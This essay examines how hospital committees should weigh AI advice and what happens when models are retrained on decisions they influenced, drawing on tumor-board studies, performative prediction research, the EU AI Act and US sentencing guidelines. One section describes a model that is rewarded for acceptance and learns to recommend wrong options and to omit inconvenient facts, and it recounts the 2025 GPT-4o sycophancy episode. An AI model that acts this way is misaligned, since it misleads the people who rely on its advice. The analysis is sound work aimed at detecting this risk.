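The fact check comes first because it is quick and may end the dispute. In *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer*, Gehrisch, Kirkgöz and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4's recommendations with a Hamburg tumor board's decisions for 45 patients. They examined all 12 disagreements and traced three to faulty or incomplete referral forms. One form wrongly recorded that the cancer had spread. Another left out three failed biopsies, and GPT-4 recommended a biopsy. The third gave a high tumor marker level that had since returned to normal.

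Gehrisch and colleagues attributed four more disagreements to GPT-4 misinterpreting a complex case or disregarding important data, and found no clear cause for the other five. They attributed none to the board, but they had used the board's decisions as the standard of comparison. None of the 45 sets of data included the patient's treatment preference. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether doctors should tell patients about such disagreements. When a patient's wishes could decide the matter, asking the patient may be more useful than convening another panel.

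The reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from the model, because people may judge the source instead of the argument. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that disclosing the source affects how much people trust ethical advice. The original committee can't be blinded, since its members remember how they voted. Removing the labels may not be enough to hide the source from the reviewers if one argument is much longer than the other.

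The committee makes the final decision because another panel may disagree with it even when neither has missed anything. In *The imitation game*, 21 sarcoma centers gave widely differing recommendations on the same five cases. The reviewers' reasons should therefore carry more weight than their disagreement.

The record should state why the committee changed or kept its decision:

| Result | What developers can learn |
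|---|---|
| Changed because of a fact in the file | The committee probably missed something |
| Changed because of a fact that was not in the file | Both sides lacked information |
| Changed without a new fact | Little, unless the blind reviewers made the same choice |
| Kept after a full review | The model may well be wrong |
| Still divided | The case may be a tie |

If the committee changes its vote after seeing the model's advice, that advice has contaminated the new vote as a label, so the reviewers' first choices are better training data. If the model was 97% likely to be right before the committee overruled it, there is a 22% chance that the committee was right to do so. If an independent panel that is right 90% of the time then supports the committee, that chance rises to 71%.

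Suppose the antibody report does predict rejection and the committee switches to patient A. The committee missed something, but that doesn't refute its original reason for choosing patient B. It may still want to give priority to people raising children alone.

### What tumor boards did after seeing a machine's advice

The Bengaluru tumor board that reconsidered its disputed breast cancer decisions later took part in a larger study of IBM's Watson for Oncology, *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2019). The board decided each case, then saw Watson's recommendation and the supporting evidence. It changed 136 of its 1,000 decisions. In 55% of these, it said Watson had provided recent evidence for a newer treatment. It cited a better personalized alternative in 30%, and new insights from patient data and clinical experience in 15%.

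The researchers describe the 13.6% as an "incremental advantage", which treats every change as an improvement. They don't report patient outcomes or an independent comparison of the old and new decisions. The board may also have changed some decisions simply because it looked again.

Agreement is no better a measure of success. In the earlier breast cancer study, the initial agreement of 73% included cases where Watson had listed the board's choice only "for consideration". According to Coiera, the board chose a treatment that Watson actually recommended in only 46% of cases. Coiera would rather know how often a board changes its mind when the program suggests something new, and how many patients' cases it must review for one patient to benefit.

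Another older program, OncoDoc2, seems to have moved decisions even further. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports that breast cancer teams' decisions matched its advice in 72.9% of cases without the program and 93.4% with it. Patients benefited only if the program's advice was better than what the teams would otherwise have chosen.

A newer study had a stricter condition for changing a decision. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), Buhr, Müller and colleagues waited until a board in Mainz had decided each of 17 cases, then showed it the advice of two small language models. The ethics committee allowed the board to change a decision only if a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

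The board changed one decision, adding an examination after a model pointed out an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. This was almost certainly an improvement, because anyone could check the scan and the missing follow-up. But with only 17 patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from near zero to 29%. Both models were also small enough to run on an ordinary laptop and much weaker than the best models of 2026.

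Stronger models may give more useful advice. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) covers 100 real cases from Split, Croatia. Two outside oncologists graded the board's decisions and the models' advice without being told which was which. GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 out of 5 in the first 50 cases and 4.79 in the rest, while the board averaged 4.14 and 4.34.

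These scores aren't quite comparable, because the board received one overall grade and the model's score is an average of three. The model's rating for overall usefulness is the closest match to the board's grade. On that measure, the model led by 0.68 points in the first 50 cases and 0.16 in the rest. The board never saw the advice, so nobody knows whether the advice would have improved its decisions. There seems to be no comparable study of a hospital ethics committee reconsidering its decisions.

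### Telling improvement from deference

When there are only two options, a committee that changes its decision after overruling the model always adopts the model's answer. If the committee gave in whenever the model was 97% likely to be right, it would correct 48 mistakes and add 14. If it gave in on the other 158 overrulings, it would correct 37 mistakes and add 121. To improve its decisions overall in that second group, the committee would have to be at least 3.3 times as likely to accept a correct objection as a mistaken one.

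A hospital can measure the effect of the model's argument by returning some randomly chosen overrulings with only a request to read the file again. If the committee changes 30% of these and 50% of those returned with the argument, the argument raises the rate of changed decisions by about 20 percentage points. Tundra Space's *Benchmarking AI for Clinical Oncology decisioNmaking (BEACON)* describes a study, due to finish in March 2027, in which two independent boards for each type of cancer will decide the same invented cases. The study could help to show how much boards differ without any model.

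Outside experts can then judge whether the changes were improvements by comparing each old decision with the new one, without knowing which came first. In the example, reviews of the 62 most confident overrulings would lead to about 45 changes in five years. If the experts preferred the new decision in 30 and the old one in 15, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable about 2% of the time.

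### Risks of asking again

Repeated challenges can wear a committee down. Suppose one challenge leads it to abandon 60% of its wrong decisions and 20% of its right ones. If each further challenge has the same effect on the decisions that remain, after three the committee will have abandoned 94% of the wrong ones and 49% of the right ones. It was three times as likely to abandon a wrong decision as a right one after one challenge, but less than twice as likely after three. A case should therefore return only once, unless someone finds a new fact.

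Members may also stop reading returned cases carefully if there are too many. The hospital should set a yearly limit and track how often the committee changes its decision. In the example, about 45 of the 62 returned decisions should change. If only five do, the model may be overconfident or the committee may be defending its first decisions. The blind reviewers can help show which is happening, because they have no earlier decision to defend.

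Asking the committee to look again only at cases where it overruled the model also puts pressure on members to agree with the model, because they can then avoid a second meeting. If the hospital sends back 12 overrulings each year, it could also send back 12 randomly chosen cases in which the committee and the model agreed. These cases would include a shared mistake only about once every four years, if the committee's errors and the model's are independent. But members could no longer avoid a review by agreeing, and reviewers couldn't assume that the model had disagreed with the committee. The hospital would also learn how often a second look changes a decision that matched the model's recommendation.

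In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel worry that a doctor who sees the AI system's diagnosis first could work backward to justify it, so they suggest a system that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis. For the same reason, reviewers should make their own choices before they read any argument.

Pozzi and colleagues cite research indicating that explanations can make users think advice is justified when it isn't. In Mainz, board members called one model's advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings and the other's in 17%. The first model still had a higher median score for medical adequacy, 5 out of 6 against 4, though the difference in scores could be due to chance. It was also the model that detected the missing examination. Its answers had a median length of 256 words, despite an instruction to stay under 100. The board's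 own recommendations had a median of 20.

An overall impression of a model is therefore a poor guide to whether its objection is right. The arguments for each option should be equally short and should cite the page of the file that supports each factual claim, so that reviewers can check it. In the kidney case, the argument for patient A could be a single sentence giving the antibody result and its page number.

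## How repeated retraining raises or lowers accuracy

Suppose the hospital retrains its transplant model every year on the committee's latest decisions. The model's advice influences some of those decisions, so each version helps shape the labels used to train the next. One round may change very little, but over many rounds the model and the committee can make each other more or less accurate.

### A curve and a 45-degree line

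Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, graph this loop as a curve. The horizontal axis shows how good a model's recommendations are, and the vertical axis shows how good people's decisions are when given them. On the 45-degree line, people do exactly as well as the model they are using.

Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases and the committee using it is right in 87%. If the developers train a new model that reproduces the committee's decisions perfectly, it will also be right in 87% of cases, and the committee may then improve on that. When the committee is less accurate than the model it uses, each new version learns from worse labels than the last.

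Accuracy stops changing where the curve meets the line, because the labels are then as accurate as the model that shaped them. This level of accuracy is a stable point. The hospital can see that the model has stopped changing, but it can't tell whether it has stopped at 95% or 75% without an independent record of the right answers.

A curve can also cross the line several times. Suppose a rising curve crosses it at 75%, 85% and 95%, lying below the line between the first two crossings and above it between the last two. A model that starts at 84% will decline to 75%, while one that starts at 86% will climb to 95%.

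When there are only two options, every overruling either corrects a wrong recommendation or reverses a right one. The curve is therefore above the line exactly when the committee is right in more than half of its overrulings. When the model's accuracy is 85%, the invented committee is right in 61% of them, so training on its decisions would improve the model. When the model's accuracy is 95%, the committee is right in only 32%, and the same training would make the model worse. Blind reviews of several years' overrulings can therefore show whether retraining will raise or lower accuracy.

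### Two invented committees

Imagine two committees that each adopt the model's advice unexamined in half of their cases and judge the other half themselves. In the cases they judge themselves, the careful committee is right 94% of the time and the hasty committee 80%. If m is the model's accuracy, their overall accuracy is:

Careful committee: 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5m = 0.47 + 0.5m

Hasty committee: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5m = 0.40 + 0.5m

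The careful committee starts with a model that is right in 80% of cases. The hasty committee starts with one that is right in 90%, which its developers might have trained on another hospital's carefully reviewed cases. After each round of retraining, the new model is exactly as accurate as its committee's latest decisions.

| Round | Careful: model | Careful: decisions | Careful: agreement | Hasty: model | Hasty: decisions | Hasty: agreement |
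|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 87% | 93% | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| 2 | 87% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 85% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 82.5% | 81.3% | 98.8% |
| Eventually | 94% | 94% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

Each round of retraining halves the distance between the model's accuracy and the stable point. The stable point doesn't depend on the starting model. A 99% accurate model would fall towards 94% with the careful committee, and a 60% accurate model would rise towards 80% with the hasty one.

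The agreement figures assume that the model and the committee make the same errors as often as possible, so they disagree only as often as the gap in their accuracy requires. Some overlap is likely, because each new model learns the committee's habits. On these figures, agreement rises in both loops but is always higher in the one whose accuracy is falling, so a manager who tracked only agreement would prefer the hasty committee.

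If the errors somehow stayed independent in every round, agreement would rise from 88% to 94% with the careful committee and fall from 87% to 84% with the hasty one. A fall in agreement is therefore worth investigating, but a rise doesn't show that anything has improved.

### What moves the stable point

In this example, the stable point is the committee's accuracy when it judges for itself. Removing the model's influence from the labels wouldn't stop the hasty committee's model from getting worse. If developers trained only on cases where they had withheld the advice, the next version's accuracy would fall to 80% immediately, instead of over many rounds, because the labels would record the committee's own judgments, which are often wrong. A model that starts out more accurate than its committee can stay that way only if it learns from something more accurate than the committee's decisions.

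Reviewing the overrulings is an efficient way to get such labels. Under the table's assumptions, the hasty committee wrongly overrules 50 recommendations per 1,000 cases in the first round, and none rightly. If a panel that is right 99% of the time relabels those 50, about 90% of the training labels are right and the model's accuracy stays the same. Relabeling a random fifth of all cases takes four times as many reviews but raises the stable point only from 80% to about 86%.

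Sühr and colleagues similarly recommend that outside experts confirm diagnoses, or that hospitals follow up patients, before a model learns from the diagnoses. At a minimum, they would train only on decisions that developers have good reason to trust.

The model may also be more accurate than its labels, as Goldberg's formulas were, or less accurate. If each new version gains two percentage points by averaging out random errors, the hasty committee's model settles at 84% instead of 80%. If each version loses two points because the model is too simple or has too little data, it settles at 76%. The total change is twice the change per version because half of every gain or loss carries into the next round.

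Accuracy changes more slowly when the committee defers more. If the hasty committee adopted 90% of the advice unexamined, its model's accuracy would fall from 90% to 89%, 88.1% and then 87.3% over three rounds, and would take about seven rounds to get halfway to the same stable point. With one round a year, few hospitals would notice the decline.

The curve's height also depends on what the people know. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), even people who use advice imperfectly benefit from it when their information overlaps little with the model's.

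### An experiment with knapsacks

Sühr and colleagues tried to measure such a curve with knapsack problems. Each problem listed 18 items with weights and values, and participants had three minutes to pack the most valuable combination without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best packing, so the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of the best possible value. In all, 1,408 people in the United Kingdom completed ten problems each. The researchers excluded those who had reloaded the page or used the back button, which left 1,289 people in the analysis.

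Participants who worked unaided averaged 90.9% of the best value. Others saw a suggested packing from one of six models. With the worst model, whose suggestions averaged 72%, people reached 89.4%, slightly below the unaided group, though the gap could be due to chance. With the best model, whose suggestions averaged 92.0%, people reached 92.6%, but this small improvement over the model could also be due to chance. The researchers therefore treat about 92% as a stable point.

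From the worst model to the best, the quality of the advice rose by 20 percentage points, but the quality of people's answers rose by only 3. If each new model perfectly reproduced people's answers, a model that started at 72% would reach about 89% after one round of retraining and 92% after two.

Some participants submitted the less valuable packing even though the screen showed the values of both their own and the model's. If they had always submitted the better one, the curve and its stable point would have been higher.

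Bonuses made no detectable difference to accuracy. People who received no bonus averaged 89.7%, and those who received 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% averaged between 88.6% and 90%. The researchers varied the bonus only for people working without advice, and participants' average pay already exceeded the minimum wage, so a hospital can't conclude from this that incentives never matter.

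The experiment is weak evidence about committees, mainly because the researchers never repeatedly retrained a model on people's decisions. To save money, they trained all six models on optimal packings, tested each once and interpolated between the results. A model that had learned from people would probably make more of the mistakes that people overlook, which would lower the curve.

The task was also unusually easy to check. Participants could compare two totals on the screen, whereas a transplant committee has no such totals for comparing two patients. The 92% figure is a share of the best possible value, not the share of problems answered correctly. Unaided participants found the best packing in only about 20% of problems. When the researchers counted only the best packing as correct, the curve stayed above the line throughout the range they tested and never reached a stable point.

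### When retraining settles

Loops like this fall under performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced in 2020 for models whose predictions change the data that later versions learn from. Their best-known result is that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For the two invented committees, a one-point change in the model's accuracy changes the accuracy of the next labels by half a point, so the strength of the response is 0.5. Retraining settles when this number is below 1.

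The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out three assumptions that the general version of the result needs. Small changes in the model must cause only small changes in the data, small changes in the data must change the training objective smoothly, and the objective must be curved enough to have one clear best answer. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining is not guaranteed to settle. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) adds that how strongly the model affects the data also determines whether valid guarantees about the model's uncertainty are achievable.

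Data that don't depend on the model make the condition easier to meet. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the feedback strength shrinks in proportion to the share of such data. If a quarter of each round's data don't depend on the model, a strength of 1.2, which is too high, falls to 0.9.

Acting on a prediction can make it look wrong or right. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to the hospital. If a high score leads to extra follow-up care, the patient may not return, and the prediction looks wrong. They contrast this with a model that predicts death. If a high score leads doctors to withdraw treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction, and the model looks right.

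Self-defeating predictions can keep a model from ever settling. Suppose every patient the model scores above 50% gets follow-up care that always works, and every other patient returns. No patients with high scores return, so a model trained on the latest round lowers their scores to zero. Nobody then gets follow-up care, everyone returns, and the next version raises the scores to 100%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a mathematical example with the same endless alternation.

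They also prove that developers can avoid it without assuming anything about how people respond. The developers use a method that learns steadily from the whole history, such as retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round, and then pick at random among the versions it has produced. No single alternative model would then have fitted the resulting data noticeably better. The random choice would be awkward for a hospital, because two similar patients could get different advice depending on which version was picked.

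Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may be less accurate than it could be. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) calculates how large the error can be at a stable point. Suppose each extra unit that a model predicts raises the average outcome by half a unit and also widens the spread of outcomes by half a unit. Under the paper's formula, retraining then settles at twice the lowest achievable error. A lower prediction would have made outcomes less variable and easier to predict, but ordinary retraining fits the latest data without accounting for how predictions affect outcomes.

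Kabra and Patel describe another problem for small committees. When each round of retraining uses the same limited number of cases, the model never quite settles, because part of last year's random error influences this year's decisions. Suppose a model estimates how often a committee favors parents from 40 cases a year, and the true figure is about half. Chance alone produces a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Kabra and Patel's formula implies a long-run error of about 9 points if the committee gives the advice half the weight in its decisions, and 18 points if it gives the advice 90%. Developers can reduce this error by training on more cases each time or by limiting how far a new version may move from the old one.

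Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. If part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, retraining can find that part even when the model's influence is much stronger, as long as a penalty keeps the predictions from growing too large. Hardt also shows that two updates are enough to measure the feedback.

Suppose a committee would choose the parent in 60% of some type of case if left alone, but gives half of the weight to the model's prediction. A model that starts at 20% moves to 40% and then 50%. The second change is half the size of the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5, and the developers can calculate that the model will settle at 60%:

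Stable prediction = (40% − 0.5 × 20%) / (1 − 0.5) = 60%

This shortcut requires only three successive versions of the model, with no right answers to compare them against. It fails if the committee's trust in the model changes between updates. The 60% is just the committee's own inclination, so if that inclination is a bias, retraining will lead the model to that bias.

None of this works well when developers see outcomes only for the people a model accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay a loan. The model accepts one type of applicant, a tenth of the total, and is retrained only on their repayments. Because the model has a simple form, raising its estimate that these applicants will repay lowers its estimate for everyone else. The retrained model ends up as far as possible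 from the best one, even though its decisions haven't changed anybody's behavior.

Their remedy is to assume a range of repayment rates for rejected applicants and train against the worst case in that range. In a simulated lending market, this performed nearly as well as retraining with every applicant's outcome. The method works best when the range is narrow, so a lender would still need some evidence about the applicants it rejects.

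### Retraining on patients the model helped

Retraining can make a model less accurate when a hospital has acted successfully on its advice. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with certain warning signs would die without extra care. A model flags all 100, and extra care saves half of the 40. The records now show 20 deaths, so a retrained model learns that these signs are half as dangerous as they are without extra care. If it stops flagging such patients, they lose that care and 40 of the next 100 die. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) warns against replacing a model with one fitted to data that the old model has already changed.

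*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated the problem with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked. They adjusted each model so that it still caught 90% of the patients it was meant to catch, then measured how many false alarms it raised.

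| Simulated use | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retrain a model that predicts death, once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Build that model after a model for kidney injury has been in use | It loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Use both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second row matters for a hospital that thinks its data are clean because it has never used a model for the task. Another model may already have changed the records. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every setting. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that they advise simulating the updating plan at each hospital before using a model there, and recording when and how predictions influence care.

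The problem also arises outside simulations. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions. Family doctors could already see the old version's scores and might have acted on them, which complicated replacing it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires recent data on patients treated without the model's help.

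A model that is never retrained can also lose accuracy, because patients and treatments change anyway. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a fixed model with regularly retrained ones over six years of emergency department records. The fixed model's area under the curve averaged 0.875, and a model retrained every six months averaged 0.893. The fixed model deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every three months did no better than retraining every six. Retraining thus tends to help when patients or treatments have changed for reasons unrelated to the model, and to hurt when the model caused the change. A hospital can't tell which has happened unless it has recorded the model's influence.

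These clinical models' advice changed what happened to patients, whereas Sühr and colleagues assume that advice changes only people's decisions and that the right answer stays the same. Both effects could harm a transplant model trained on kidney survival, because its advice influences who gets the kidney and perhaps how closely doctors watch that patient afterwards.

### Rewarding a model for being accepted

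Developers sometimes skip labels and reward a model whenever people accept its output. This strengthens the feedback loop, because the model learns what it can get people to accept.

Suppose a committee undervalues waiting time. In cases that depend on it, the committee accepts 40% of recommendations for the right patient and 95% of recommendations for the wrong one. A model that earns a reward for each acceptance will learn to recommend the wrong patient. Acceptance in these cases rises from 40% to 95%, while the share of right decisions falls from 40% to 5%. If the model also writes explanations, it can earn more acceptances by sounding certain or by leaving out an antibody result that might start an argument.

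*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) makes the same distinction for programming. The goal is for the user and the AI system together to produce code that is correct and easy to maintain, not just code that the user accepts.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were complaining that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from being too agreeable.

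OpenAI's tests before release resembled a committee's agreement rate. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreeableness and released the update anyway.

The update combined several changes, so the case doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves. A thumbs-up from one person in a private chat is also a much looser judgment than a committee's vote. But a committee has far fewer people to notice flattery. ChatGPT had millions of users, and they noticed it within days. Seven members who see 200 recommendations a year may instead feel that the model has come to understand them.

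### Which measurements reveal decline

The next table compares measurements from the first two rounds of the invented loops, again under the assumption that the errors overlap as much as possible.

| Measurement | Careful committee | Hasty committee |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 93% → 96.5% | 95% → 97.5% |
| Overrulings per 1,000 cases | 70 → 35 | 50 → 25 |
| New model's accuracy if the latest decisions count as correct | 100% | 100% |
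| Model's accuracy on a fixed set of reviewed cases | 80% → 87% | 90% → 85% |
| Overrulings in which reviewers side with the committee | Nearly all | Almost none |

Only the last two rows distinguish the loops, and both require someone other than the committee to judge what was right. The third row is the most misleading, because developers routinely report a model's accuracy on recent data. When those data are the committee's own decisions, accuracy measures only how well the model imitates the committee.

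Developers can also detect decline quickly with the held-back cases they use to test updates. When the hasty committee's model falls from 90% to 85% accuracy, the new version gets about 10 of 200 such cases wrong that the old version got right, and corrects none of the old version's errors. If the two versions were equally good, all 10 differences would favor the old version only about once in 1,000 tests. Reviewers need to retire cases from the set when treatments or moral standards change.

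Overall performance measures can hide a decline. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes hospital data in which repeated updates may have raised the false alarm rate while the area under the curve looked steady. If every patient's score creeps upward, the ranking behind that measure stays the same, but more healthy patients cross the alert threshold. The underlying study also found that retraining on the full history was more reliable than repeatedly updating with only recent data.

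Repeated retraining may reduce accuracy on rare cases first. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) studied models that learn from medical records written by other models. Rare but critical findings, such as a collapsed lung, disappeared from the generated records, and the models remained falsely confident. Doctors who didn't know the source of the records judged them clinically useless after two generations. A committee's decisions are not machine-written text, so a model that learns from them should deteriorate more slowly, if at all. Still, developers could count how often each version recommends an unusual option and ask reviewers to look at those cases if the number keeps falling.

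Two other records help explain a change once developers have found it. The first is the committee's judgments in cases without advice. If these are moving toward the model's, the members may be learning from the model as well as teaching it. Developers should also record when the membership changed, because new members can shift the whole curve.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act addresses these loops in paragraph 4 of its article on accuracy (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

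The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set two starting dates. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include university admissions and credit scoring, the rule applies from December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices, it applies from August 2, 2028. The rule generally covers systems already on the market by their starting date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

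The paragraph plainly covers a model that updates itself while in use, but it is less clear whether it covers one that developers retrain once a year and release as a new version, which is how the invented loops work. It also doesn't set a limit on decline or specify a measurement. Technical standards may eventually fill in these details, but only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

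## Two long records: US sentencing guidelines and Supreme Court forecasts

The invented committees went through a few rounds of feedback, while two American records cover much longer periods. Federal judges have received a recommended range for most sentences since 1987 and have been free to reject it since 2005. For the second record, researchers tested a computer forecast of US Supreme Court decisions against nearly two centuries of cases. The forecast played no part in those decisions, so the justices' votes aren't contaminated labels.

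### Advice built from past sentences

In the early 1980s, federal judges gave widely different sentences to similar offenders for similar crimes. Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in 1984 to narrow these differences. The Commission began by studying how judges had been sentencing. Its original introduction to the guidelines, reprinted in the Commission's *Amendment 836*, describes an analysis of some 40,000 convictions, with more detailed reports on 10,000 of them, to find which facts had affected the sentence.

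A judge who uses the guidelines adds up points for the crime to reach an offense level from 1 to 43, then combines it with the offender's criminal history to get a sentencing range in months. The top of the range can't exceed the bottom by more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater. Six extra levels roughly double the sentence. Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty in Virginia to dealing in crack and powder cocaine. According to *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the quantity of drugs put him at level 32, and his false testimony at a codefendant's trial raised this to 34. With his criminal record, the range was 168 to 210 months, plus 60 months for a gun.

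The guidelines thus resemble a model that developers train on votes and then correct by hand. Averaging thousands of sentences removed much of the random variation between judges. The Commission also corrected what it saw as systematic errors, such as punishing economic crime less severely than comparable offenses and giving probation too often for tax evasion. Congress required other changes, including longer sentences for drug offenses.

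From the start, the Commission planned to learn from overrulings. A judge could depart from the range in an unusual case but had to state the reason. The Commission would monitor when judges departed and why, and could propose amendments to Congress every year. For example, physical injury often affected sentences for robbery, so the robbery guideline included it, but injury was too rare in fraud cases to appear in the fraud guideline. A judge sentencing someone whose fraud had led to an injury could depart, and if many judges did so, the Commission could add injury to the fraud guideline.

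### After judges could say no

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not use binding guidelines to raise a sentence based on facts that no jury had found and the defendant had not admitted. To fix this, it made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they can then apply the general factors that Congress set by statute and choose a different sentence, known as a variance.

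The next table gives the share of sentences within the guideline range. All the figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Those for 2016 to 2025 are from its *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, and the last figure, which is preliminary, is from its *Quarterly Data Report* (2026). Single years are fiscal years, which end in September.

| Period | Within the range |
|---|---|
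| October 2004 to January 11, 2005 (binding) | 70.9% |
| January 12 to September 2005 (advisory) | 61.6% |
| December 2007 to September 2008 | 59.2% |
| 2016 | 48.6% |
| 2019 | 51.4% |
| 2022 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | 45.7% |
| 2025 | 51.5% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 59.1% |

The share fell by nine percentage points almost as soon as judges were free to disagree. So some of the earlier agreement was probably just obedience, and a model trained on those sentences would have learned the rule instead of the judges' opinions.

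Much of the rise since 2022 has causes other than judges coming to accept the advice. In some districts, prosecutors offer a shorter sentence to defendants who plead guilty quickly. The Commission used to count these sentences as departures. Since November 2025, the discount has lowered the range itself, so the same sentence can now count as within it. Without these cases, the latest figure would be 54.1% instead of 59.1%.

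The mix of cases has also changed. *New USSC Data Shows Increase in Immigration Cases, Decrease in Drug Cases* reports that immigration made up 30% of cases in 2024. That rose to nearly 38% in 2025. Judges stayed within the range in 69.8% of immigration cases in 2025 but in only 40.3% of all others. At those rates, the extra immigration cases explain about two of the six percentage points by which the overall within-range share rose that year. Outside immigration, the within-range share was 43.0% in the following six months, only slightly higher than before.

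A sentence outside the range doesn't always mean that the judge rejected the advice, either. In 2025, 48.5% of sentences fell outside the range, but in more than half of those cases the prosecution had supported a lower sentence, often because the defendant had helped with another case. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in 18.6% of all cases and above it in 4.8%.

The Commission's early records didn't make this distinction clearly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Statistical Analysis of Federal Sentencing Data* (2012) explains that the Commission had attributed one large group of departures to the courts. When it reviewed those from 2001, it found that about 40% cited some benefit to the government. It then introduced separate categories for sentences that the prosecution had supported. A hospital could make the same mistake if a surgeon withdrew an organ and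 the log recorded the change as the committee's disagreement with the model.

### The same advice in different courtrooms

Judges in some districts reject the range much more often than judges in others. New York has four federal districts, all under the same appeals court. Between October 2025 and March 2026, judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in 48.7% of cases in the Eastern District, which includes Brooklyn, and 20.0% in the Western District, which includes Buffalo.

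Differences in the mix of common crimes between the two districts can't explain a rate of almost 49%, because the national rate was between 27% and 31% for drug trafficking, firearms, fraud, robbery and money laundering, and only 6% for immigration. Cases of the same type can still differ in seriousness, and prosecutors' habits also affect the rate. In the Northern District of California, the prosecution sought a lower sentence in 41.7% of cases, which left judges fewer chances to go below the range on their own.

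The rates at which judges in Brooklyn and Buffalo went below the range differed by 28.7 percentage points. If the two courts had received exactly the same cases, they would have disagreed about whether to go below the range in at least 28.7% of them, and the label a model learned from each of those cases would have depended on which court heard it. The real figure could be lower because the cases differed, or higher because two courts with the same rate can still disagree about particular defendants.

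Comparing judges in the same courthouse would be better evidence of inconsistency, provided the court assigned cases at random, because local crime and local prosecutors could not then explain a large gap between judges. A persistent gap would be a systematic difference between them. Averaging across judges would reduce its effect, though the average might not match any judge's view.

### The crack cocaine guideline

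The guidelines for crack cocaine are the clearest case of judges objecting to a rule that was itself flawed. In 1986, Congress set a minimum sentence of five years for dealing in 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine, and ten years for 50 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder. The Commission usually started from past sentences when it wrote guidelines, but for crack it extended this 100-to-1 ratio to every quantity. Sentences for crack were three to six times as long as those for the same amount of powder, although the two are forms of the same drug. A dealer who bought powder and turned it into crack could receive a longer sentence than the supplier who sold it.

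Kimbrough's guideline range, including the gun offense, was 228 to 270 months. The range would have been 97 to 106 months if all the cocaine had been powder. The judge considered the crack guideline unjust and imposed 180 months, the minimum the law allowed. An appeals court rejected the sentence because it rested on disagreement with the guideline, but the Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

The Court's reasoning depended on where the guideline came from. The Court suggested that appeals courts might look more closely at a judge's decision to reject a guideline in an ordinary case purely over policy. But the crack guideline did not come from the Commission's usual study of past sentences, and the Commission had since criticized it. Developers can apply the same reasoning to a model's weights. A weight set by hand, without data, deserves less trust when a committee rejects it than one estimated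 from thousands of decisions.

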